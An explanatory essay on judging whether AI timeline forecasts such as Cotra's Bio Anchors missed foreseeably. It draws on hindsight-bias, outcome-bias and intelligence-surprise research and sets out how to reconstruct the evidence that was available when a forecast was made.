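# Judging whether AI forecasting misses were foreseeable

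## What counts as a miss, and what it means to call one foreseeable

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or impact, and how likely it is to do so by a given year. The estimates matter for planning, since a funder who expects powerful AI in forty years will back different work from one who thinks it could come in ten. When a forecast turns out badly wrong, people argue over whether the forecaster made an avoidable mistake or the world changed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. The argument is hard to settle, partly because people use "wrong" and "could have expected" in several senses.

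The best-documented case is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described this change as a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The model's median date for TAI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

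By 2026 Cotra's date looked decades too late. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put the error at about twenty years and found it puzzling, because most of the model's premises had held up well. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to an entire human research staff. Judging whether Cotra's date was a mistake or a surprise requires knowing what went into it.

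### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra dated transformative AI indirectly, by asking when some developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were at work. She therefore had to estimate how much computation such a model would need and how much a developer could buy. She measured both in FLOP, or elementary arithmetic operations.

Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. To get from running a model to training it, she used this formula:

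Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation (about 10¹⁶ FLOP) the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network (about 3 × 10¹⁴). The bracket converts parameters into the number of training examples, about 10¹³, using values of K and α based on earlier networks. H is the "effective horizon", how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. This is about a second for guessing the next word, but might be years for learning to do scientific research.

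H was Cotra's biggest uncertainty, so she made three separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons. She derived three more anchors from biology in other ways. The weights in the table are her probabilities that each anchor describes the workable route that needs the least compute. The central estimates are from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a walk-through of the model.

| Anchor | What guides the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
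|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
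| Evolution | Computation in all ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is the total computation done by 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with a tiny worm's nervous system performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra also cut off the low end of every distribution. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, since DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program had used roughly that much at a cost of about a million dollars.

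The other half of the model is three growth curves, which Rohin Shah described in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Cotra released the work. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed to reach the same performance every two to three years. All three curves eventually level off.

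A rough hand calculation for 2050 shows how the model's two halves fit together. By then, spending has reached its ceiling of about $500 billion. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and twelve price halvings raise that to 4 × 10²⁰, so the largest run is about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms halve the compute needed twelve times, which makes that run equivalent to one about 4,000 times larger in 2020, or a little under 10³⁶ FLOP. That exceeds the centre of the medium-horizon anchor but falls short of the long-horizon one. This estimate is somewhat high because it ignores the levelling off; the full model's probability for 2050 was about 47%.

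### Medians, ranges and Monte Carlo sampling

Multiplying best guesses together, as above, gives a single number without showing how far off it might be. Forecasters usually address this with Monte Carlo sampling. The forecaster describes each uncertain input as a distribution, and a computer draws one random value from each, runs the formula on those values and records the result. It repeats this many times, say 10,000. When the results are sorted from lowest to highest, the middle one is the median. The 500th and 9,500th are the ends of a 90% range, which means the forecaster is claiming a 90% chance that the true value lies between them.

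Sampling from distributions can shift the central estimate as well as show the spread. Shah multiplied Cotra's medians for a one-second horizon and got 10²⁹ FLOP, while her distributions centred on 10³⁰. He suspected the gap came simply from working with whole distributions instead of single numbers, as one would expect when some inputs are lopsided.

Cotra told Filan that the model's estimate of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 80% range ran from 2031, the 10th percentile, to beyond 2100, where the 90th percentile lay.

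A range like that covers only the uncertainty the forecaster included. For any given year, Cotra treated the computation required as a distribution and the computation affordable as a single figure. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, later called the model overconfident because it used fixed values for how fast chip prices would fall and algorithms would improve. The criticism is fair, because a range of twenty-two orders of magnitude for the computation required doesn't cover an error in the growth rate of affordable computation. Cotra did widen her personal forecast to allow for what the model left out, though she thought that extra uncertainty was the smaller part of the total.

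### Whether Bio Anchors missed

A miss is an outcome far from the forecast, or outside the range the forecaster stated. The two tests can give different results. If transformative AI arrives in 2033, Cotra's median will have been about twenty years too late, but the date will be within her 80% range. If it arrives in 2029, her forecast will be a miss by both tests.

The event Bio Anchors forecast has also not happened yet. The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so anyone who calls the forecast wrong in 2026 is comparing it with newer forecasts. Those mostly point to earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and Todd himself had all predicted slower progress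 than occurred. However, Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute still put its median at 2050 in spring 2026. The panel's target was AI that beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. That target differs from both Cotra's and an automated research staff, so the dates are not directly comparable.

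Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, has a defence that would shrink the miss further. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the date works better as a loose upper limit than as a best guess, because training one giant model is a brute-force route and cheaper routes might get there first. That reading also suits Open Philanthropy's question, which was whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible enough to act on. But Cotra told Filan that the median was the output she trusted most, so she did give a point forecast, even if the method is also useful for setting a bound.

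Forecasts of inputs are easier to check than forecasts of transformative AI, because their dates arrive sooner. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters predicted some of the same quantities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that the current estimate of computation per dollar already lay outside the tournament's 90% range, which is a miss by the stricter test.

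### Four verdicts

Even a real miss may come from a sound forecast, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. A forecaster who rightly gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Cotra's figures gave roughly a one-in-twelve chance of an arrival by 2030, so an arrival by then would be some evidence against the model but far from proof that it was faulty.

A miss can also come from modeller error, which is a mistake the forecaster could have avoided by making better use of the evidence available at the time. Such mistakes range from a slip in arithmetic to a narrow estimate where the evidence supported a wide one. Cotra said she had spent most of her effort on the computation required and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes. Those less-studied inputs are the natural place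 to look for modeller error, and algorithmic progress was much faster than she assumed.

Structural change is a different kind of explanation. Here the process that generates the outcome itself changes, and past patterns stop holding. Sometimes a forecaster could have given the change some weight without knowing what form it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Bio Anchors partly on these grounds: if the current approach would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner. He did not have to name the better one. "Something will replace this method within thirty years" is a claim that can carry a probability. (Alexander's view is that no such replacement has come so far and that the existing approach simply paid off faster, so Yudkowsky's argument illustrates the reasoning better than it illustrates success.)

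The last verdict is that the forecaster could not have given the change any weight, because nothing available at the time pointed to even that type of event. In that case, the forecaster is not to blame. This verdict is hard to establish because it claims that no such evidence existed. A single old memo predicting the change would seem to refute it, though whether it does depends on what one takes the memo to prove.

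One forecast can also earn several verdicts together, with an error in one input and a structural change in another.

### Foresaw, could have, should have

An old memo proves that someone foresaw the outcome, which is a historical claim and often a weak one. Cotra described to Filan a 1990s tradition, associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, in which people expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, once a computer as powerful as the brain was cheap. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, those people will have had the date about right. But Cotra knew their argument and rejected it because they had counted the cost of the computer and mostly left out the cost of finding the program to run on it. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gave 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period. It is a more careful dissent, but it had two more years of data behind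 it, so it cannot show what was visible in 2020.

To say that a competent forecaster *could* have foreseen an outcome means that the data existed, the forecaster could have obtained them, and some technique available at the time would have led from them to a substantial probability of that outcome. To say that the forecaster *should* have foreseen it is a stronger claim, because it means that ordinary good practice would have led to that probability despite reasonable arguments against it.

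In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction missed, but it is harder to say whether the miss was foreseeable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the most substantial early critic of that sort of optimism. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, read the period's writings and asked himself whether Dreyfus would have convinced him at the time. He guessed so but was not confident, and he was unsure that he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions himself. A reader could have been persuaded by Dreyfus, but decades later it is still an open question whether a sensible reader should have been.

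When we judge a forecaster, calling an outcome foreseeable means that it should have been foreseen, in the sense that it deserved substantial probability given the evidence and methods available at the forecast date. How much competence to expect of the forecaster is a separate question. A substantial probability can be below 50%, so a forecaster who gave 30% to something that then happened did not fail to foresee it. Cotra described the threshold that mattered to Open Philanthropy as "tens of percent".

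### Scoring the difference in bits

Foreseeability depends on how much probability an outcome deserved, so a method for scoring probabilities is useful. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives an event 40%, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their scores are log₂(0.4) = −1.32 and log₂(0.1) = −3.32. The first forecaster is ahead by two bits, because each bit represents a doubling of the probability and 40% is 10% doubled twice. Anyone who gave the event zero scores minus infinity.

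The two-bit difference is also a measure of evidence. A judge who began with no preference between these forecasters should now favour the one who said 40% by four to one, which is useful evidence but could easily be luck. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been log₂(0.6) and log₂(0.9), and the same forecaster would have lost by about 0.6 bits. Over a long run of such questions, a forecaster who always says 40% will outscore one who always says 10% only if more than about 23% of the events happen.

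## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of a past forecast

Deciding what probability an outcome deserved is harder than counting bits from a forecaster's recorded probability, because the reviewer usually knows what happened. This knowledge can cause hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning its outcome, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. A reviewer with this bias will think the old evidence pointed to the outcome more strongly than it did, and so tend to find modeller error where there was none.

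### One war, four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on this effect in 1975. He gave Israeli university students 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper). One was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on plains.

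Five groups of students read the account and judged how likely each of four outcomes was in light of the passage. For four of the groups, the passage included an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

| Outcome | Average estimate, no ending | Average estimate from students who read that ending |
|---|---|---|
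| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. People gave the reported ending a higher probability in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an ending roughly doubled its apparent odds, a distortion of about one bit. The increase was largest for endings that had looked unlikely beforehand.

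A distortion of one bit, which doubles the odds, could easily change the verdict on an AI forecast. If the evidence in 2020 justified a 10% chance of some development, a reviewer with this distortion would see it as 18%, and would see a justified 20% as 33%. A forecaster who gave a sensible low figure would then seem to have ignored a development with a chance in the "tens of percent" that Open Philanthropy cared about. Only about 2% of the students who read an ending called the outcome certain, so a reviewer who admits that things could have gone differently may still have the bias.

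The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each statement in the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-language version, those who read that the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those with no ending gave it 4.28. This may be the more troublesome result for anyone reviewing a forecast, since much of the work is deciding which old documents the forecaster should have taken seriously.

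In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't been told the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Reviewing somebody else's forecast is similar to this last task.

One objection is that outcomes are evidence and people ought to learn from them. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, accept this and illustrate it with an urn. Someone who has drawn two red balls and two blue ones, and then draws another blue, should put the chance of blue above 50%. Likewise, fast AI progress since 2020 is a good reason to revise one's beliefs about how quickly algorithms improve, but it cannot change what the evidence available in 2020 supported. The objection has some force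 against the first experiment but very little against the other two, where the students' task was to ignore the outcome.

### Remembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth also tested how people recall their own predictions. In 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their figures, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

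For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. According to a line fitted to the results, students who had given an event a 20% probability would remember giving it about 61%, although some of the points used to fit the line come from five or fewer answers. The effect was much weaker for events the students thought had not happened, where 57% of them generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not far from chance.

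Students believed that 10% of the events to which they had originally given no chance had occurred. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that forgetting such surprises would keep people from learning from them. A person who said 30% but remembers saying 50% will resolve to be ready for 50% events in future, and the next 30% event will surprise them again. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which drew on this study in a book for analysts, adds that analysts rarely appear, or rarely let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following.

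Making an explicit prediction did little to protect students from this distortion. Some students had missed the first session and could only reconstruct what they would have predicted, and their errors followed much the same pattern. A written forecast therefore helps a reviewer who rereads it much more than a forecaster who only remembers writing it.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

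The two studies measured somewhat different things, which later psychologists separated. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review by Roese and Vohs, describes three levels of the bias, each including the one below it.

The lowest level of hindsight bias is memory distortion, or "I said it would happen". Researchers measure it, as Fischhoff and Beyth did, by comparing people's recalled estimates with their recorded ones. For example, a grant-maker who accepted the 2050 date in Cotra's Bio Anchors report when it came out might now recall having leaned towards the 2030s. An email or spreadsheet from the time would show which date they favoured.

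The next level up is inevitability ("It had to happen"), which is a belief about the world. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree that no other outcome was possible. For example, a reviewer might argue that once companies could afford much larger training runs, today's systems were bound to follow. Yet in 2020 it was still possible that the gains from larger networks would tail off, or that investors would refuse to pay for the next run. The reviewer may quote every number in Cotra's report correctly and still write as if neither had been possible.

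The top level is foreseeability, or "I knew it would happen", a belief about one's own ability to predict. At this level, the reviewer thinks that anyone who tried GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could see what was coming, and that he or she did see it. The term is awkward here because whether an outcome was foreseeable depends on the evidence available at the time, and a reviewer can feel strongly that an outcome was foreseeable when it was not.

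This feeling can also extend well beyond the case that produced it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple, learned that one of the two had had an affair, and guessed which. Those told they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and that the video supported their guess. They later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Someone who made one good call about AI timelines might draw a similarly broad conclusion about their own forecasting ability.

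### Where the bias comes from

Much of the distortion comes from how memory normally works. People connect a new fact with what they already know, which strengthens their memory of older facts that fit it, while the others fade. In one study that Roese and Vohs cite, people read a story about a date that ended in rape, and a week later they misremembered its details in ways that matched the ending. Any judgement they then made from those details would have been biased, even if their reasoning was perfect.

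People also look for explanations, and a good explanation makes an outcome seem inevitable. A surprising event can produce more hindsight bias than an expected one if people find a story that explains it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people thinking about the future can accept that many causes may lead to many results, but that when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and trace it to one or a few causes. Roese and Vohs add that people often stop at the first cause they find, which tends to be something an individual did. The miss in Bio Anchors is easy to explain this way because algorithmic progress is an obvious cause to blame. "She got one input wrong" may be true, but such a simple explanation makes the error look easier to avoid than it may have been.

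Another cause is metacognitive, meaning it involves people's impressions of their own thinking. When an explanation comes easily, people mistake the ease for certainty. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and the difficulty made the outcome seem less obvious. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

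Motives also affect hindsight bias. A predictable world is more comfortable than a random one, and people with a strong need for control or certainty show more of the bias. People also like to think well of themselves, which can strengthen or weaken the bias depending on whether they had any responsibility for the result.

According to Roese and Vohs, these causes act mainly at different levels. Memory processes mainly distort recall, explaining the outcome mainly makes it seem inevitable, and ease and motive mainly affect how foreseeable it seems. They rely on experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff, who found in 2010 that the levels can vary independently. The levels are only partly separate, since a person who feels "I knew it" usually comes to feel "it had to happen" too. Roese and Vohs call the evidence for the scheme sparse. The scheme is still useful as a checklist, because a reviewer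 who has dealt with one level may not have dealt with another.

### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), where d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. A correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of roughly 0.35, so the two analyses found effects of similar size.

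In both analyses, general-knowledge questions produced larger effects than other material, so the averages may overstate the effect for real events. But people review AI forecasts years later, with many explanations available, which should make the bias worse. Any estimate of the net effect would be a guess.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success is the largest study, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the ignore-the-ending task to 890 people and found a d of 0.60. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 study of hindsight in judging experimental results, and found a d of 0.40 with 608 people.

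One of the failures is a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), also called *Hindsight Bias*, which ran the ignore-the-ending task on 431 Brazilians. It found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't, with a combined d of only 0.12. The other, by Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words, so it may not be an independent failure.

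Many studies have found this bias, so it is probably real, but its size varies too much for a reviewer to correct for it with a formula. For example, halving the odds of every outcome that now looks obvious would overcorrect some judgements and undercorrect others.

### How political experts recalled and excused their misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts, who, unlike the students asked about the Gurkhas, had reputations at stake. He went back to the experts once the results were known. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book of the same name, many of them claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. This makes it hard to begin a review because, as Tetlock observed, it is hard to tell people they were wrong if they think they were right.

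Some experts accepted that their forecast had failed, but often made excuses. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who claimed to be at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time overall. Those who had been wrong often said that politics is almost impossible to predict. Others said they had been almost right, because the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, could have saved communism.

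The argument about the coup may be correct. But if the Soviet Union nearly survived, then the experts who predicted its collapse were nearly wrong, and they very rarely said so. The same test applies to AI forecasts. Anyone who defends Bio Anchors as nearly right because most of its premises held up should also ask how close the people with shorter timelines came to being wrong.

Tetlock gave a broader example in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the 1980s, American conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change, while liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing it back towards Stalinism. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, but afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives, for instance, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

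Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds when a result surprised them. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19%. Foxes were also less prone to hindsight effects.

A worked example shows how large that difference is. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that AI progress will be slow. The expert says that some breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening by a given date if that view is right, and a 40% chance if the rival view is right. The breakthrough happens. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the slow view should fall to

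(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5

An expert who updated as much as Tetlock's foxes would end up about 62% confident in their original view, and one who updated as much as the hedgehogs would end up about 74% confident, even though the evidence had reduced the view's probability to 50%. Misremembering the forecast makes it easier to update too little. An expert who misremembers giving the breakthrough a 40% chance on the slow view as well would see no reason to update at all.

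### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision or forecast by how things turned out. It can lead a reviewer to judge a forecaster unfairly even when the reviewer correctly estimates how likely the outcome was beforehand. Hindsight bias distorts that estimate by making the outcome seem to have been more likely than it was. People often confuse the two, and *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) lists outcome bias among other names for hindsight bias.

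In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient or whether to accept a gamble, and what the decision-maker had known. Some readers learned that things had gone well and others that they had gone badly. Readers rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the result was good. Some descriptions gave the odds, so a distorted estimate of how likely the bad result had been could hardly explain the whole difference in ratings.

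Suppose a forecaster gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, and a reviewer who has checked the evidence agrees that 8% was about right. The reviewer shows outcome bias if they then mark the forecast down as careless because transformative AI arrives in 2029. Praising a careless 60% forecast because the AI arrived would be equally mistaken.

The outcome is some evidence of a forecast's quality, which is why the log score works. It is most informative when the reviewer knows nothing else about the forecast, and a single result should add little once the reviewer has examined the model, its inputs and the reasons for them. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and then gets a poor annual evaluation because that one person turned out badly. The results of a hundred hires would be much better evidence of the manager's judgement.

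### What helps

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that it has no discernible effect. Asking people to set the outcome aside does little better. In Fischhoff's original experiments, the average distortion was 10.8 points without that instruction, 9.2 with it, and 8.7 when students guessed other people's answers. Neither drop was statistically significant. Readers should therefore not count on a reviewer's promise to judge a forecast only by what people knew in 2020.

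Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject, but Roese and Vohs note that Guilbault and colleagues, who included more studies of expertise and defined it more strictly, found no relation.

Roese and Vohs have more confidence in considering the opposite, which means explaining how an outcome that did not occur could have come about. Their main example is a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses and learned which was correct. Physicians who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though they still showed some. For Bio Anchors, this would mean explaining how AI progress after 2020 could plausibly have been slow, using only facts available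 in 2020.

It is unclear how much considering the opposite helps. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective but give no typical size for the improvement. Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both findings can be true, because the average covers every kind of attempt, including weak ones, and the studies also differed in other ways. Even so, the average is a reason to treat the method as a partial remedy.

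The method can also backfire if a reviewer lists too many alternatives. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* discusses how hindsight bias varies with how easily alternatives come to mind. In the experiments that Roese and Vohs review, thinking of two ways things could have gone differently reduced the bias more than thinking of ten. People struggle to come up with the eighth or ninth, and they take that difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was very likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most. A committee that asks each member for a dozen ways AI progress might have stalled could leave its members more convinced than before that it would never have stalled.

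Some alternatives tend to increase hindsight bias. "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match" describes a different result, but it also gives a satisfying reason for the defeat, and thoughts like this tend to make the bias worse. "If Cotra had spent longer on algorithmic progress, she would have got the date right" has the same form. It may be true, and it belongs in a review as a hypothesis to test, but it will not help the reviewer see how uncertain the outcome was in 2020. Imagining that algorithms improved slowly after 2020 is a better way to do that.

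Fischhoff's retrospective suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce hindsight bias where warnings fail. That is a reason to use dated records, and judges (people or models) who assess the old evidence without knowing what happened, rather than rely on people's efforts to ignore the outcome.

### Calling it unforeseeable

Knowing the outcome can also make it seem less predictable than it was. After a failure, the person responsible may find it convenient to believe "I never could have seen it coming." Several of the studies that Roese and Vohs review found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, but others found more. For example, after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

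One explanation is that the effect of knowing the outcome depends on who was in control. People who feel responsible for a setback say that nobody could have predicted it, while bystanders, including voters and sports fans, say they saw it coming. If this holds for AI forecasts, forecasters and their colleagues will tend to call a miss unforeseeable and onlookers will tend to call it obvious, whatever the evidence was. Reviewers would therefore have reason to give little weight to either reaction.

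Another explanation is that people respond to a bad outcome in two ways at once. They work out why it happened, which makes it seem inevitable, and they protect their self-esteem by denying that they could have known. An AI company or a funder could believe, without feeling any conflict, that the technology was always going to arrive about now and that no reasonable person would have planned for it.

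The claim that nobody could have known is sometimes right, but it should be consistent with what the forecaster said before the outcome. Tetlock's experts who later called politics unpredictable had been 80% certain of their forecasts. If they had believed then that politics was unpredictable, their probabilities should have been closer to even. Likewise, anyone who now defends Bio Anchors by saying that the growth rates it held fixed were unknowable has conceded Hobbhahn's criticism.

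## Reconstructing what could have been known at the time

Reviewers cannot unlearn what happened after a forecast, but they can collect the dated documents and data that the forecaster could have consulted. This record is a firmer basis for judgement than their own sense of what was obvious. They can also give it to someone who doesn't know the outcome and ask that person to judge instead.

### Building the evidence record

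The reviewer first establishes the forecast date, which can be awkward. Cotra released Bio Anchors as a draft in 2020 and discussed it in an interview with Filan in 2021. A result that appeared in between could count against what she said in the interview, but not against the draft. If a forecaster kept revising, each version needs its own date and record of what was known.

The reviewer then copies out the forecast's exact wording, including its definitions, probabilities and conditions, and leaves it unchanged, because definitions tend to drift over the years. A reviewer who replaces Cotra's "transformative AI" with "AI that can replace a research staff" is judging a different forecast. The model's output and Cotra's wider personal forecast also need separate entries.

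Gathering the evidence takes the most work. Ikani and Meyer (2022) show one way to do it in *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, which investigates why EU leaders failed to anticipate the Arab uprisings of 2010–11 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. They first used material from the time, such as think-tank reports and quality news coverage, to draw up timelines of what the most authoritative public sources had claimed and how officials had received each claim. They then added 55 interviews with officials who differed in policy views, rank and location, to limit the effect of hindsight. They also compared the EU with two better-equipped governments, the United States and Britain. Neither had shown more foresight, which makes it hard to blame the EU's surprise on its limited means of collecting intelligence.

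Each item in the record needs the date on which the information first became public. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a study of language models that forecast past events, has the model list every fact it relies on with that date, and a human reviewer could use the same format. The date on a current database entry may not be enough, because people revise old figures. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many data repositories no longer report the original numbers. A reviewer who looked up those earnings today could easily conclude that analysts in 2000 had ignored figures that were not yet public.

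Finally, the reviewer marks each item as public, private or not yet measured. Three years before the Arab uprisings, the EU's intelligence analysis centre wrote a paper that correctly anticipated key aspects of them, but few people received it. EU delegations in the region couldn't read the centre's classified reports because they had neither secure communications nor secure reading rooms. So although the EU had a warning, it would be unfair to say that its diplomats in Tunis ignored it. Unpublished results inside an AI company in 2020 would also count as private, unless the forecaster had access to them.

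"Not yet measured" is the hardest label to apply. Suppose that in 2024 somebody estimated the speed of algorithmic progress using only AI systems that existed by 2020. The systems were public in 2020, but the estimate did not exist. The record should list the systems and the estimate separately, and note how much work the estimate would have taken in 2020 and whether the method was available then. It would be fair to expect a forecaster whose model depended on that number to spend a week applying a known method, but not to spend a year on a method that nobody had invented.

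### Signals and noise

The instruction to gather evidence pointing in every direction comes largely from the study of Pearl Harbor. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes in 1941, yet the attack on the fleet in Hawaii came as a surprise. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, attributed the surprise to the difficulty of interpreting the evidence, rather than to criminal negligence by officers in the Pacific or a plot by the President, as others had alleged. Washington had plenty of signals, her term for evidence that points to a particular danger, but before the attack analysts had to pick them out from a great deal of noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them.

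One of the most damning signals before Pearl Harbor was a September 1941 message in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. The message looks like a plan for an air raid when read alone, but Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. If Japan had attacked the Soviet Union that winter, historians would now be quoting the reports about Siberia and treating the Honolulu message as noise.

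A reviewer who collects only the warnings that came true can't tell how informative those warnings were. Suppose a type of warning appears before 90% of attacks, but also in 30% of comparable periods when no attack follows. Because the warning is three times as common before an attack, it should triple the odds, raising a 1% chance of an attack to about 3%. A reviewer who looks only at periods before attacks can't work this out, because they have no way to estimate the 30%.

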